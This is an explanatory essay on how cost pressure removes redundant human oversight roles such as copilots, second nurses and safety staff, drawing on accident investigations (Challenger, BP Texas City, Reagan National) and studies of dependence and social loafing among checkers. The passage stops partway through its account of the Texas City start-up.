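# Cost pressure and the removal of redundant human oversight roles

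## What second operators, reviewers and safety staff do, and how their posts disappear

A redundant oversight role is a post whose holder watches or checks work that another person or a machine is already doing, so that one failure is not enough to cause harm. Examples include the pilot who monitors the instruments while a colleague flies, the engineer who must approve a change to a program before it goes live, and the person in the driving seat of a self-driving test car, ready to brake if the car does not. Such posts are common in aviation, rail, chemical plants, hospitals and nuclear forces, and more recently in companies that run large online services or build artificial intelligence. Each one costs a salary, and once a system has run well for some years, the person watching it can seem to have little to do. Many employers then cut the post. US freight railways, for instance, went from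 crews of about five to crews of two.

Engineers use "redundant" as praise for a spare part that keeps the machine running when the main part fails, but in ordinary use the word is closer to an insult. Schnapp (2019), in *pro redundantia*, traces its bad name to the Latin *redundantia*, which meant an excess or overflow, and observes that in industrial societies a redundant thing is by definition something to trim. A safety engineer and a finance director can therefore agree that a post is redundant when the engineer means that it provides backup and the director means that it can be cut.

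*Aircraft Carrier Flight Operations at Sea* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) is a well-known study of redundancy in people rather than parts. It defines operational redundancy as the ability to get a task done when the unit that normally does it fails or falters. Organisations achieve this by duplication, where two units do the same job, or by overlap, where their jobs partly coincide. Carriers have little room for duplicates, and the study found that the US Navy relied mostly on people who had their own main job but could also follow someone else's and do it in an emergency. Much redundancy is therefore in posts whose titles don't indicate it, and cutting those posts can remove it unnoticed.

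### Operators, reviewers and safety teams

Redundant oversight roles come in three main kinds. A second operator works alongside the first during the task, such as a copilot, a train conductor, a second controller in an airport tower, or the safety operator of an automated vehicle, who watches the vehicle and takes over when needed. The second operator may have only seconds to act.

A review layer is a step at which someone other than the author must approve work before it takes effect. The reviewer checks finished work, such as a drug dose, a block of code or the plan for a new product, and their main power is to withhold approval.

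An independent safety team looks at the system as a whole, often over months or years. NASA's safety staff are among the best documented, thanks to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which reported in 1986 on the loss of the shuttle and the seven people aboard. At Marshall Space Flight Center, which oversaw the shuttle's booster rockets, safety staff checked that hardware met its specifications and acted as what the Commission calls a "watch dog" over the engineers' judgement. That role requires independence, but the safety offices at Marshall and at Kennedy Space Center answered to the organisations whose work they checked. The Commission recommended a safety office separate from the programmes, with a head who would report directly to NASA's Administrator, and NASA set one up.

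### What the second person contributes

Second operators and reviewers most obviously help by noticing errors. Before an aircraft lands on a carrier, crews must set four separate engines for its weight and speed so that they can absorb the pull when its hook catches a wire. As many as a dozen people around the ship follow the settings over the communications net, and two separate stations repeat them. Rochlin and colleagues report that experienced crew members mostly listen for anything that does not fit. By April 1987 the USS *Enterprise* had made 250,000 of these landings, requiring about a million settings, with no recorded setting error that led to the loss of an aircraft. The researchers credit the cross-checking and the crew's familiarity with one another's jobs. It is hard to say how much these helped, because the Navy did not document wrong settings that somebody corrected in time.

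Some errors only show up across many repetitions of a task. Hot gas damaged the O-rings, the rubber seals in the main joints of the shuttle's boosters, on only one of the first nine flights. It damaged them on more than half of the flights from the tenth to the twenty-fifth, which was *Challenger*'s last. Nobody plotted the trend. Marshall's director of reliability and quality assurance told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that it would have been obvious if anyone had assembled the data properly. A safety team exists to find patterns like this one, which people busy with the next launch can easily miss.

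A person who notices an error also needs the authority to get it corrected. A copilot can take the controls, and a reviewer can refuse to sign. Marshall's safety staff were short-handed and worked under the director of engineering, which left them in a weaker position to stop anything.

A second operator can also take over from a colleague who collapses. In February 2024 the copilot of a Lufthansa flight from Frankfurt to Seville fainted while the captain was in the lavatory, and the aircraft, with 205 people on board, flew for ten minutes with no pilot in control. Citing the Spanish investigators' report, Stambaugh (2025) writes in *Lufthansa flight flew without a pilot for 10 minutes after copilot fainted* that the autopilot held the aircraft steady, although the unconscious man moved some of the controls. *Pilot incapacitation occurrences 2010–2014*, a review by ATSB, Australia's transport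 safety investigator, puts the rate of pilot incapacitation at about one in 34,000 flights by large airliners, with stomach illness as the main cause. Most cases ended the pilot's duty for that flight, but they usually had little effect on the flight itself because another pilot could take over.

Much of a second person's job is practical work other than checking. When the US Department of Transportation announced a rule in 2024 requiring two-person train crews, it said the second member sets hand brakes, throws switches that can't be operated remotely, obtains permission to enter a stretch of track, and helps in emergencies. The department was defending its own rule, so it had an interest in making the second member look necessary, but these are concrete tasks that somebody still has to do after the post is removed.

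Having a partner also affects how people behave. Railway workers told the department that engineer and conductor help each other avoid danger, and a partner who talks and asks questions can keep a person alert through a dull shift. A partner is also a witness. The US Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013) applies this to nuclear weapons. Its purpose is to prevent a lone individual from making a mistake with a weapon or carrying out an unauthorised procedure on one, so the partner guards against both error and sabotage. Without a partner present, supervisors have to monitor from a distance, and they may not do it. Managers at Uber's self-driving unit, which had cut the operators in each test car from two to one, could review how their operators behaved on the road but rarely did, according to the accident findings that Heavy Duty Trucking summarised.

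### How the posts disappear

The most direct form of removal is consolidation, in which one person takes on the duties of two posts. In 1999, while cutting fixed costs by nearly a quarter, BP merged two control-board operator posts at its Texas City refinery into one. According to the US Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), BP put the merger through management of change, a formal procedure for assessing the risk of a change before making it, and the reviewers recommended an extra operator to help at critical moments during start-ups and shutdowns. In 2001 BP gave the remaining operator a third unit to run, and a second review called for two board operators at every planned start-up. Managers adopted this only in part, and the written procedure brought in a second operator only for certain steps.

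On 23 March 2005 one man was running all three units. BP estimated that this took 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift when the units were running steadily, and he was also starting up part of one unit. A tower overfilled, and the explosion killed 15 people. The CSB also blamed fatigue (he had worked 29 days in a row) and a control display that hid the imbalance between flow into and out of the tower, so we can't say that a second operator would have prevented the disaster. But the merger had come with a safety condition, which was no longer being met.

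Oversight posts also disappear more slowly, when people leave and are not replaced. After the shuttle's test flights, NASA declared the vehicle "operational". The safety offices at Marshall then shrank as people left, while headquarters reorganised and transferred its own safety staff. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident thought the apparent reason was a belief that routine flights would need less checking. But the number of flights was rising, and so was the number of anomalies to track. By 1986 the Chief Engineer, responsible for safety across the agency, had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's maintainability, reliability and quality assurance, and another spent a tenth.

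Sometimes the duties formally remain but pass to line staff who are already busy. At the Hickson & Welch chemical works in Castleford, England, a reorganisation left inexperienced team leaders, under an overworked area manager, to organise the cleaning of a vessel that held potentially unstable sludge. Fires killed five employees there in 1992. The case appears in *Organisational change and major accident hazards*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive.

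Software can also replace human reviewers. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (May 2025) describes internal documents in which Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its product risk assessments. Until then, human reviewers had done nearly all of them, checking, for example, whether a new Instagram feature could harm minors or violate users' privacy. Meta said that software would make only low-risk decisions and people would still handle complex cases, according to The Decoder's *Meta plans to automate 90% of its internal risk and data protection checks*. The system works from questionnaires that product teams fill in, so its assessments depend heavily on what those teams report about their own products. Because these were only plans, they do not show whether the software reviews products worse than people did.

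An oversight job can also be kept while each person supervises more machines. The robotaxi company Waymo uses remote assistance agents, each of whom may serve several vehicles. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. A safety operator watches one car continuously, whereas Waymo's agents watch none continuously and respond to requests from the driving software. If the software fails to detect that it needs help, it sends no request. Whether 70 agents are too few therefore depends critically on the quality of the software and cannot be judged from the ratio alone.

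An exemption meant for unusual times can become the normal arrangement. The tower at Washington's Reagan National Airport had a separate controller position for helicopters. In 2016 its policy was that this position "must be open". The wording had changed to "must normally be decombined" (staffed separately) by 2023 and "should normally be decombined" by 2024, according to *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Soper, 2026), a presentation for the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator. On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near the airport, and 67 people died. The NTSB (2026) found that one controller was handling both helicopters and airplanes at the time. The separate helicopter position had been open for less than an hour and a half that day.

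The NTSB's statement of probable cause included the tower team's degraded performance under the workload of the combined positions. The board also blamed the failure to act on known risks in the helicopter routes and the heavy reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other. KION reported that the board considered the tower adequately staffed and did not think staffing levels alone had caused the crash. A tower can lose a second controller without a budget cut, because the position can stay closed even when there are enough people on the roster.

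### Why nobody notices

No one announced in any of these cases that a safeguard had ended. The management terms for such changes help to hide the loss. HSE's list includes "delayering", "multi-skilling", "downsizing" and "business process re-engineering", none of which refers to a check. In the regulator's experience, companies often do not analyse and control changes to the organisation as thoroughly as changes to the plant. An engineer expects to fill in a form before removing a relief valve, but a manager may not think of leaving a supervisor's job vacant as a change to the plant's defences.

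Often there is no record either. Soper notes that Reagan National's controllers did not have to log when they combined the helicopter position with the other one. The tower's procedures also gave supervisors no tool for weighing risks as they arose, according to a companion presentation on human performance, the NTSB's *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026). Staff can also skip a check that still exists on paper. In a single anecdote from *Checking is important for everyday life* (2024), a post by the consultancy Human Reliability, an observer describes a deputy ward sister who did everything by the book in the morning but after lunch waved off a colleague who had asked for a second check.

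Some safety staff also perform functions that nobody wrote down. NASA's Crew Safety Panel met 24 times between 1974 and 1978. Its official purpose was to identify hazards to shuttle crews and advise managers on them. Because its members came from engineering, project management and the astronaut office, it also kept those groups talking to one another about safety. When its chairman retired in 1981, NASA merged the panel with a subpanel that did not take over its members or functions. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the shuttle programme had no focal point for flight safety after that. HSE warns that most industrial sites depend on undocumented knowledge, relationships and activities, which a reorganisation can wipe out unless someone makes an effort to ask the people involved.

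Safety staff can help reduce their own role. In 1983 the director of safety at Johnson Space Center submitted a change that ended the duty to report flight safety problems and trends to the managers of the whole shuttle programme. He later said he had wanted to streamline a system that was unproductive now that the shuttle was operational. Three years later, nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference held the night before *Challenger*'s launch. The Commission heard many hours of testimony before it realised that no witness had mentioned the safety staff.

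### Removals that are justified

Many cuts to second-person roles are justified, because a second checker is often a poor substitute for eliminating the hazard. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability* (2026), a paper on system safety, makes this case, arguing that the most effective measures replace dangerous materials with harmless ones, simplify the system, or add interlocks that block dangerous actions. In wiring, one of the paper's examples, colour coding and connectors that fit only their proper partners reduce mistakes. If a plug cannot go into the wrong socket, an inspector who only looked for wrong plugs has nothing left to find, and the employer can reasonably move that inspector to other work.

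Regulators accept this too. HSE says reorganisation is often an opportunity to improve safety, because it makes people reappraise their safeguards and clarify who is responsible for what. US federal rules generally require at least two crew members on a train, but some passenger and tourist operations may run with one, according to the eCFR, the online edition of those rules. Some posts never did much good, and the money spent on them could improve safety more elsewhere.

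A justified removal can look the same at the time as an erosion, in which protection is gradually lost without anyone deciding to give it up. The saving is the same, the safety record up to then may be equally clean, and the managers involved may be equally sincere.

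## How much safety a second person adds

The amount of safety an employer loses by cutting a checker depends on how often that checker catches faults the first person misses. In the simplest case the two fail independently, meaning that one person's lapse doesn't make the other's more likely. The chance that both fail is then the product of their failure rates. If each misses a certain kind of fault one time in a hundred, both miss it one time in ten thousand, and removing the second person makes undetected faults 100 times as common.

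Two colleagues rarely make errors independently. They often look at the same screen, learned the job from the same instructor and get tired on the same night shift. Their dependence is the degree to which one checker's failure makes the other's more likely, and even a little dependence removes most of the benefit of a second checker.

### The arithmetic of dependence

Nuclear engineers have had a standard way to allow for dependence since the early 1980s. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, draft 1980, final edition 1983) gives a method for estimating how often plant operators make mistakes. An analyst judges how closely two tasks are connected in function, place and time, and picks one of five levels of dependence. Each level has a formula for the chance that the second task fails once the first has failed. In the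 table, p is the failure rate the second person would have if the two worked independently, and the figures assume a failure rate of 0.01 for each person.

| Dependence | Chance that the second person fails, given that the first has | The same, for p = 0.01 | Chance that both fail | Undetected faults after removing the second person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | p | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 100 times as many |
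| Low | (1 + 19p)/20 | 0.06 | 0.0006 | 17 times |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p)/7 | 0.15 | 0.0015 | 6.6 times |
| High | (1 + p)/2 | 0.505 | 0.005 | 2 times |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | no change |

Yang and Park (2026) show in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that all five formulas have the form d + (1 − d)p, where d is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. One way to read this is that when the first person fails, the second is certain to fail too in a share d of cases, and fails at the usual rate p in the rest.

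Dependence limits how much safety a second person can add. However small p becomes, removing that person cannot multiply undetected faults by more than 1/d, which is 20 at low dependence, 7 at moderate and 2 at high. Suppose an employer retrains both people until each errs one time in a thousand instead of one in a hundred. The factor in the last column rises from 100 to 1,000 with no dependence, but only from 17 to just under 20 with low dependence.

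Two checkers' errors can be highly dependent even if the checkers don't influence each other. If 98% of faults are so obvious that nobody misses them, and the other 2% are so obscure that anyone misses half of them, each checker misses 1% of all faults. Even when the two work separately, a quarter of the obscure faults, or 0.5% of the total, will get past both. The second person only halves the number of undetected faults, which is about what the formula for high dependence gives. To do better, that person would need a different method or different information, so that faults obscure to one checker are obvious to the other.

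The values 1/20, 1/7 and 1/2 have no documented technical basis. The handbook recommended revising them once data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years. Yang and Park made a preliminary attempt to measure d, using student operators who started up a simulated reactor. Their estimates for eight pairs of steps ranged from 20% to 100%. In one pair, two of 15 students failed the first step, and both then failed the second. Each estimate rests on only one or two such double failures, and the experiment followed successive mistakes by one person, whereas a second checker might see things differently. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has developed a newer model of how a first failure changes the circumstances of later actions. The old formulas are still useful for comparing arrangements, but the table's figures are not forecasts.

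Dependence alone can make a second person useless but not harmful. A pair does worse than one person only if sharing the task also makes each of them less careful. If each person's failure rate rises from 0.01 to 0.02 and dependence is high, the chance that both fail is 0.02 × 0.51, or 0.0102, slightly above the 0.01 for one person working alone. At moderate dependence, each person's failure rate would have to rise above 0.05 before the pair did worse than one person, and with no dependence it would have to rise above 0.10.

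### Experiments on shared monitoring

Social loafing is the tendency to put in less effort when someone else shares the task. It matters a great deal for people who monitor machines, because one attentive person could often do the whole job, and each partner may suspect this.

*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka and colleagues, 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone, all using automated decision aids. Sometimes the aid failed to report a problem, and sometimes it gave an instruction that other information contradicted. Crews were as likely as individuals to miss the unreported problems and to follow the bad instructions. Training people about the danger of over-trusting automation reduced the number of bad instructions they followed, but not the number of unreported problems they missed.

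The crew experiment did not record how much checking each person did, so we can't tell from it whether people put in less effort. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) counted the checks. Thirty-six people, nearly all students, ran a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. One of their three simultaneous tasks was to verify an automated system's diagnoses by opening two raw readings for each one. Some participants did this alone, while others believed that they shared the job with the person at the next workstation and that only the team's result would count.

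People working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 diagnoses on average, and people with a partner checked 85. The pairs covered 125, counting a diagnosis if either partner had checked it. Two people checking independently at the solo rate would have covered about 137, so the pairs lost roughly half of the possible gain to loafing.

The difference between 125 and 112 was not statistically significant, and Cymek and colleagues concluded that loafing can cancel out the benefit of a second person. That conclusion is too strong. The pairs left 19 diagnoses unchecked and the individuals left 32, and an experiment with 36 people could easily miss a real improvement of that size. But participants with a partner checked slightly less as the session went on, while those working alone checked slightly more. This trend is worrying because a working shift lasts much longer than the 48-minute session.

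The automation in that experiment never failed, so there were no faults to catch. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) reports two further experiments that measured fault detection. People who shared the monitoring and expected only a team result found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone, and their combined performance was no better than one person's. People who shared the job but expected feedback on their individual performance monitored about as well as people working alone, so their teams did better than individuals. This is the most encouraging laboratory finding, because an employer can arrange individual feedback without hiring anyone.

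Many reviewers come second in a sequence and see what the first checker concluded. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, describe an earlier experiment in which two people inspected chemical products one after the other. Second inspectors who learned that their partner rarely made mistakes checked less often over time and missed more defects than people who inspected alone.

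In their own experiment, a robot arm took the place of the first inspector. Forty-two students spent about 90 minutes searching 320 images of circuit boards for defects. The robot only appeared to inspect the boards, and the experimenters had decided in advance which defects it would mark. It marked every defect in the first three-quarters of the session and then missed five. Students who believed they were double-checking the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, compared with 4.2 for students who worked alone and saw no marks. Both groups uncovered nearly all of each board and spent about the same time on it. The researchers think the students checking the robot looked at the defects without taking them in.

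Five missed defects per person is limited evidence, but it allows an estimate of how much the second check helped. The person checking after the robot overlooked, on average, 1.7 of the five defects it had missed, so removing that person would have roughly tripled the number that got through. A checker as attentive as the students who worked alone would have overlooked only 0.8, and removing that checker would have multiplied the number by more than six. The human inspector was therefore well worth having, despite being much less attentive than a manager might assume.

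*Lean back or lean in?* summarises earlier research which found that people loaf more when nobody can tell who contributed what, when a partner performs well, and when the partners' contributions duplicate each other. A redundant oversight role in a reliable system can easily meet all these conditions. Loafing also overlaps with automation complacency, the poor monitoring of a system that rarely fails, which affects lone operators too.

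### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals provide evidence from outside the laboratory, since many require two nurses to verify a drug before one of them gives it to a patient. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines with one nurse checking and 2.12 with two. At those rates, removing the second nurse would multiply errors by about 1.4, a smaller effect than the formula for high dependence gives. The researchers who made the comparison doubted that the difference mattered much to patients.

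A much more detailed study, *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook and colleagues, 2020), suggests why the benefit is so small. Observers followed 298 nurses in a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. They distinguished independent checks from "primed" ones, in which the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, such as the dose. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 doses. Nurses did a primed check for 92.5% of these and an independent check for only 36, or 1%.

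Westbrook and colleagues found no significant association between double-checking and errors where policy required the check. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the data were compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to a 21% increase. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show much about how well they work.

The result was different for the other 1,577 doses, where a double-check was optional. Nurses chose to do one for about a quarter of them, and the odds of an error were 29% lower when they did. Perhaps a nurse who asks for a check wants to know the answer, and the colleague takes the request seriously. But the nurses who asked may also have been more careful to begin with, and it's hard to separate the two explanations in an observational study.

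Primed checks are a predictable response to how wards operate. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses skipped or weakened checks because of interruptions, time pressure, crowded medication rooms, the lack of a free colleague, and a belief that the risk was low. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's wards, found that nurses used primed checks to supply the two signatures the rule required. One nurse asked why she should repeat the whole process for a dose that hadn't changed in three shifts. Her question was reasonable, but the hospital's records would have contained two signatures whether or not she repeated it.

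The wider literature is poor. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) found 13 studies, three of them of good quality. One of the three showed fewer errors with double-checking, one showed no association, and the third reported only how often nurses followed the policy. The reviewers concluded that the evidence of a benefit was insufficient. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices agreed that good studies were scarce but disputed this conclusion, and in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them* it urged hospitals to keep using independent checks selectively.

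Results have been more favourable in experiments where the second person makes a real check. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) assigned nurses to single or double checks in a simulated patient case and found that double-checking improved error detection. One physician usually manages an emergency patient alone, but a randomised trial described in ACEP Now (*Cross checking between emergency physicians reduces adverse events*) found that systematic cross-checking between physicians reduced medical errors.

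Even a primed check takes time. Westbrook and colleagues timed the average double-check at 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses. Researchers in Hospital + Healthcare's *Outdated, overused and ineffective* question whether mandatory double-checking should continue, since large studies have found no safety benefit from double-checking as nurses actually do it. English hospitals have some freedom to cut back. According to Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson (2026), in *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines*, regulations there require double-checks only for intravenous drugs and medicines that need complex calculations, yet the practice is widespread. A feasibility study listed in ISRCTN, a register of clinical studies, received ethics approval in June 2026 and will test a structured way for wards to reduce routine double-checks.

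A check that adds no safety can be either removed or repaired. Removing it looks sensible for a familiar tablet, and the time might do patients more good elsewhere. For a chemotherapy infusion, I would want hospitals to try an independent check before concluding that a second nurse adds nothing.

### Sagan's case against adding guards

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that extra people can reduce safety. His article *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) responds to calls for more guards at US nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and describes several ways redundancy can backfire. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces long passages of the article.

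An added component can cause a failure that destroys the others. An extra engine can keep an aircraft flying if the others stop, but it can also catch fire and bring the aircraft down. Sagan reports that Boeing used this kind of analysis when it chose two engines for the 777 instead of three or more. Similarly, each added guard might be an insider working with the attackers.

People also take bigger risks when they have a backup. Sagan's example is the *Challenger* launch. Engineers worried that cold would stop the main O-ring in a booster joint from sealing, and four senior managers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, at first supported a delay. They changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them that there was a second O-ring, but the cold stiffened both rings. Other accounts put more weight on pressure to launch or on how NASA habitually judged acceptable risk, but the managers'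 reliance on the backup is hard to dispute.

Sagan's remaining mechanism is social loafing, which he calls social shirking. In his example, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If any one guard can stop the attack, two guards succeed 84% of the time, three 83%, four 76% and five only 56%. A sixth guard reduces everyone's effectiveness to zero. Even on these pessimistic assumptions, the second guard is worth having because the failure rate falls from 25% to 16%, though without shirking it would fall to about 6%.

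Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the collapse comes from the way Sagan modelled shirking. If each new guard multiplies colleagues' effectiveness by 0.85 instead of subtracting 15 points, the force's overall effectiveness peaks at about 92% with five guards and then declines slowly. With a multiplier of 0.95, it climbs to nearly 100% and stays there for any realistic force size. Nobody had published data showing which version was right. Bunn thought the multiplicative one more plausible because people experienced in securing such sites often employ large forces.

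Adding guards can also make each guard more effective. Some guards at US nuclear plants had said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, and Bunn expected them to be more likely to fight if they thought they could win. A larger force also makes it possible to require two people for any critical act, which can reduce the risk from insiders. For example, two guards might each have a one in 1,000 chance of being a traitor. If either can open the vault alone, the second guard roughly doubles the risk. If opening it requires both, and their loyalties are independent, the risk falls to one in a million.

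In *Redundancy and nuclear security*, Apostolakis (2004) went further and argued that redundancy in Sagan's sense has little relevance to nuclear security. That seems too dismissive, given how readily people loaf in experiments. But Sagan showed that extra people can do harm under certain assumptions, and he did not recommend against adding guards.

### Making two checkers independent

Much of the lost benefit comes from how employers arrange the second person's job, which they can change. The simplest fix is a blind check, in which the second person reaches an answer before seeing the first person's. For example, a second nurse can calculate a dose from the prescription before comparing it with the syringe. This removes the influence of the first answer, but it doesn't help with faults that anyone would find hard to spot.

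To notice that an instrument has failed, a second operator needs to read a different one, because someone who reads the same display will repeat its error. The reactor simulations provide a weak hint of this. Yang and Park estimated that dependence between two steps was 26 percentage points lower when the steps used different parts of the control display.

A checklist prompt can direct attention to information the checker would otherwise ignore. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* describes a simulation in which a second nurse used a checklist to look for drugs intended for the wrong patient. Nurses detected 15% of these errors when the checklist did not mention patient identifiers, and 80% when it included an instruction to verify them.

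Separate incentives matter because a checker may see a fault and still have reasons to let it pass. At NASA, safety staff who answered to the same organisation as the engineers could come under the same pressure to launch. According to Zhao and colleagues, junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's preparation. A separate reporting line helps with the kind of pressure seen at NASA, and individual feedback of the kind Cymek tested gives each checker a reason to look properly.

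Independent checking makes the second person more expensive, because a nurse who repeats a calculation from scratch needs time that a ward with no spare nurse cannot provide. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend reserving mandatory double-checks for higher-risk situations and providing the staff to do them. A few independent checks may well protect patients better than thousands in which the second nurse only signs.

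An employer can also measure what the second person adds instead of guessing at the level of dependence. Bunn proposed using the mock attacks that US nuclear sites already run to compare guard forces of different sizes. He wanted teams independent of the guards to design the exercises, because guards are unlikely to consider that they might shirk. But the guards know when a mock attack is under way, and people tend not to shirk when they know they are being tested.

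## Why budgets single out the redundant post

A post that prevents accidents can look like waste in a budget. Its cost appears in the accounts every month, but the accidents it prevents don't appear anywhere. A manager who cuts the post gets credit for the saving within the year. If the cut leads to an accident, the accident will probably happen years later, and workers and neighbours will bear part of the loss.

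### The sums for society, the firm and the manager

Suppose a plant keeps a second operator on duty round the clock, which takes about four people on rotating shifts and costs $500,000 a year. An accident would do $100 million of harm, counting deaths, injuries and damage, and the second operator lowers the yearly chance of one from 1% to 0.4%. On average the post prevents $600,000 of harm a year (0.6% of $100 million), so society gains $100,000 a year by keeping it, after subtracting its cost.

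If the firm bears only 30% of the loss, the post saves it $180,000 a year, and cutting the post leaves it $320,000 a year better off on average. Keeping the post would save the firm money only if it bore more than 83% of the loss.

For a manager with a three-year tenure, the cut saves a certain $1.5 million and raises the chance of an accident in that time from 1.2% to 3.0%. About 97 out of 100 managers who make this cut will finish their tenure without an accident, and can truthfully report that it did no visible harm. Over 20 years, the cut raises the chance of an accident from 8% to 18%, but by then several other people will have held the manager's job.

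The case for the post is also fragile because it depends on how much the second operator reduces the risk of an accident, which nobody can observe. In the example, the second operator cuts the risk from 1% to 0.4% a year. That is slightly better than two highly dependent checkers can achieve, since the second can at most halve the risk. If the post only halved the risk, to 0.5% a year, the harm it prevented would exactly equal its cost. The finance department knows the exact salaries, but accidents are too rare for a single plant to tell 0.4% from 0.5%.

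### Theories of drift

The psychologist James Reason described the wider problem in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997) as a contest between production and protection. Both need money and staff, but managers get daily figures on output and cost, while the only sign of successful protection is that nothing happens. Reason also argued that organisations tend to convert safety improvements into more production. After the Davy lamp made miners' lights less likely to ignite gas, mine owners opened seams that had been too dangerous to work, and explosions increased.

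Jens Rasmussen's *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) gives a more mechanical account. It describes people working within three limits: bankruptcy, unbearable workload and unsafe work. Within these limits, people constantly try small variations in how they do things, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of molecules in a gas. Because managers push activity away from bankruptcy and workers look for ways to save effort, this random movement becomes a steady migration towards the safety boundary. A safety campaign can push the other way, but only while it lasts.

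Redundant defences are especially vulnerable in this model. If a plant has several safeguards against the same accident, removing one has no immediate visible effect. Whether the removal is safe depends on the state of the others, which different departments often manage. One manager may cut a second operator because the tank has an alarm, while another postpones repairing the alarm because operators are watching the tank. Rasmussen concluded that such defences are likely to degenerate over time when cost pressure dominates.

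The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987 after leaving the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. Rasmussen traces the disaster to choices about the ship's design, the harbour, cargo, passenger numbers, schedules and crew working patterns. People in different parts of the business had each tried to run their own part economically, and none could see how their choices combined.

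The sociologist Diane Vaughan put less weight on deliberate economising in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of how NASA came to accept damage to the O-rings in the shuttle's boosters. Engineers at first treated the damage as a departure from the design, but they analysed it and decided that the joint still had a margin of safety, and the shuttle flew again. They then treated similar damage on later flights as expected, and each safe return seemed to confirm their analysis. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, and stressed that the people involved were mostly following NASA's rules. Something similar can happen with staffing. Somebody has to justify the first start-up with one operator as an exception, but after several uneventful ones the crew treats it as normal practice.

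In *Drift into Failure* (2011), the safety researcher and pilot Sidney Dekker describes drift as a slow movement towards danger through small steps that each look reasonable. One of his cases is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed in January 2000, killing all 88 people on board, after a screw mechanism in the tail failed. The interval between its greasings had grown in stages from a few hundred flight hours to about 2,500. Each extension was modest compared with the previous interval, and the lack of trouble so far seemed to support it.

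### The Texas City refinery

These pressures are unusually well documented at BP's Texas City refinery, where an explosion in 2005 followed the merger of two control-board posts into one. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) reviewed more than 30,000 documents, including budgets and internal emails, as well as the control-room data.

The pressure to cut staff at the Texas City refinery began before BP owned it. In 1994 its then owner, Amoco, compared its staffing with industry benchmarks from Solomon. Matching the average of the leanest quarter of refineries would have meant cutting 18% of posts at Texas City and a sister site in Indiana, saving $22 million to $33 million. Matching the best would have meant cutting 31%, which would have left crews just large enough for normal operations, with nobody to spare for absences or emergency shutdowns. The benchmarks covered costs and staffing but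 had no specific measure of process safety (the prevention of fires, explosions and chemical releases), so a second operator counted only as a cost.

BP merged with Amoco at the end of 1998. The following year its chief executive set a target of cutting cash costs by at least 25% within about two years, and the head of refining told colleagues to treat it as a directive. One refinery's leader refused to make the full cut because they thought it was unsafe after years of earlier reductions. Texas City came close to the target. It merged the control-board posts and cut inspection, maintenance, supervision, training courses and fire drills. In late 2004 BP asked its refineries to cut another 25%. The head of Texas City objected and won back less than half of the proposed cut.

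Meanwhile the refinery was planning to depend more on its remaining staff. In July 2004 its managers presented a strategy of choosing "people-dependent" controls over new equipment wherever possible, because such controls needed less capital. The managers acknowledged that staff would have to work within a "shrinking margin for human error". The CSB points out that chemical industry guidance ranks procedures, which rely on people acting correctly and in time, as the least reliable kind of safeguard.

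The union complained in November 2000 that some units were running with fewer operators than an emergency shutdown required. Five months before the explosion, a supervisor with long experience of the unit told managers that its control board needed two operators, particularly when something went wrong. Consultants who surveyed the refinery in late 2004 found that staff considered understaffing a major cause of accidents. They also found it was more acceptable to avoid spending on the plant's condition, because the consequences might come "on someone else's watch". Texas City had nine plant managers between 1997 and the explosion, so the three-year tenure in the example above is long by comparison.

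On the night of 22 March 2005, the crew began the start-up by putting liquid into a 170-foot tower that separates light from heavy hydrocarbons. The level gauge covered only part of the bottom nine feet. The crew filled the tower past the top of the gauge's range, as crews often did, and one of the tower's two high-level alarms failed to sound. The man in charge of the filling went home about an hour early, and the next shift had only one line about the work in the log.

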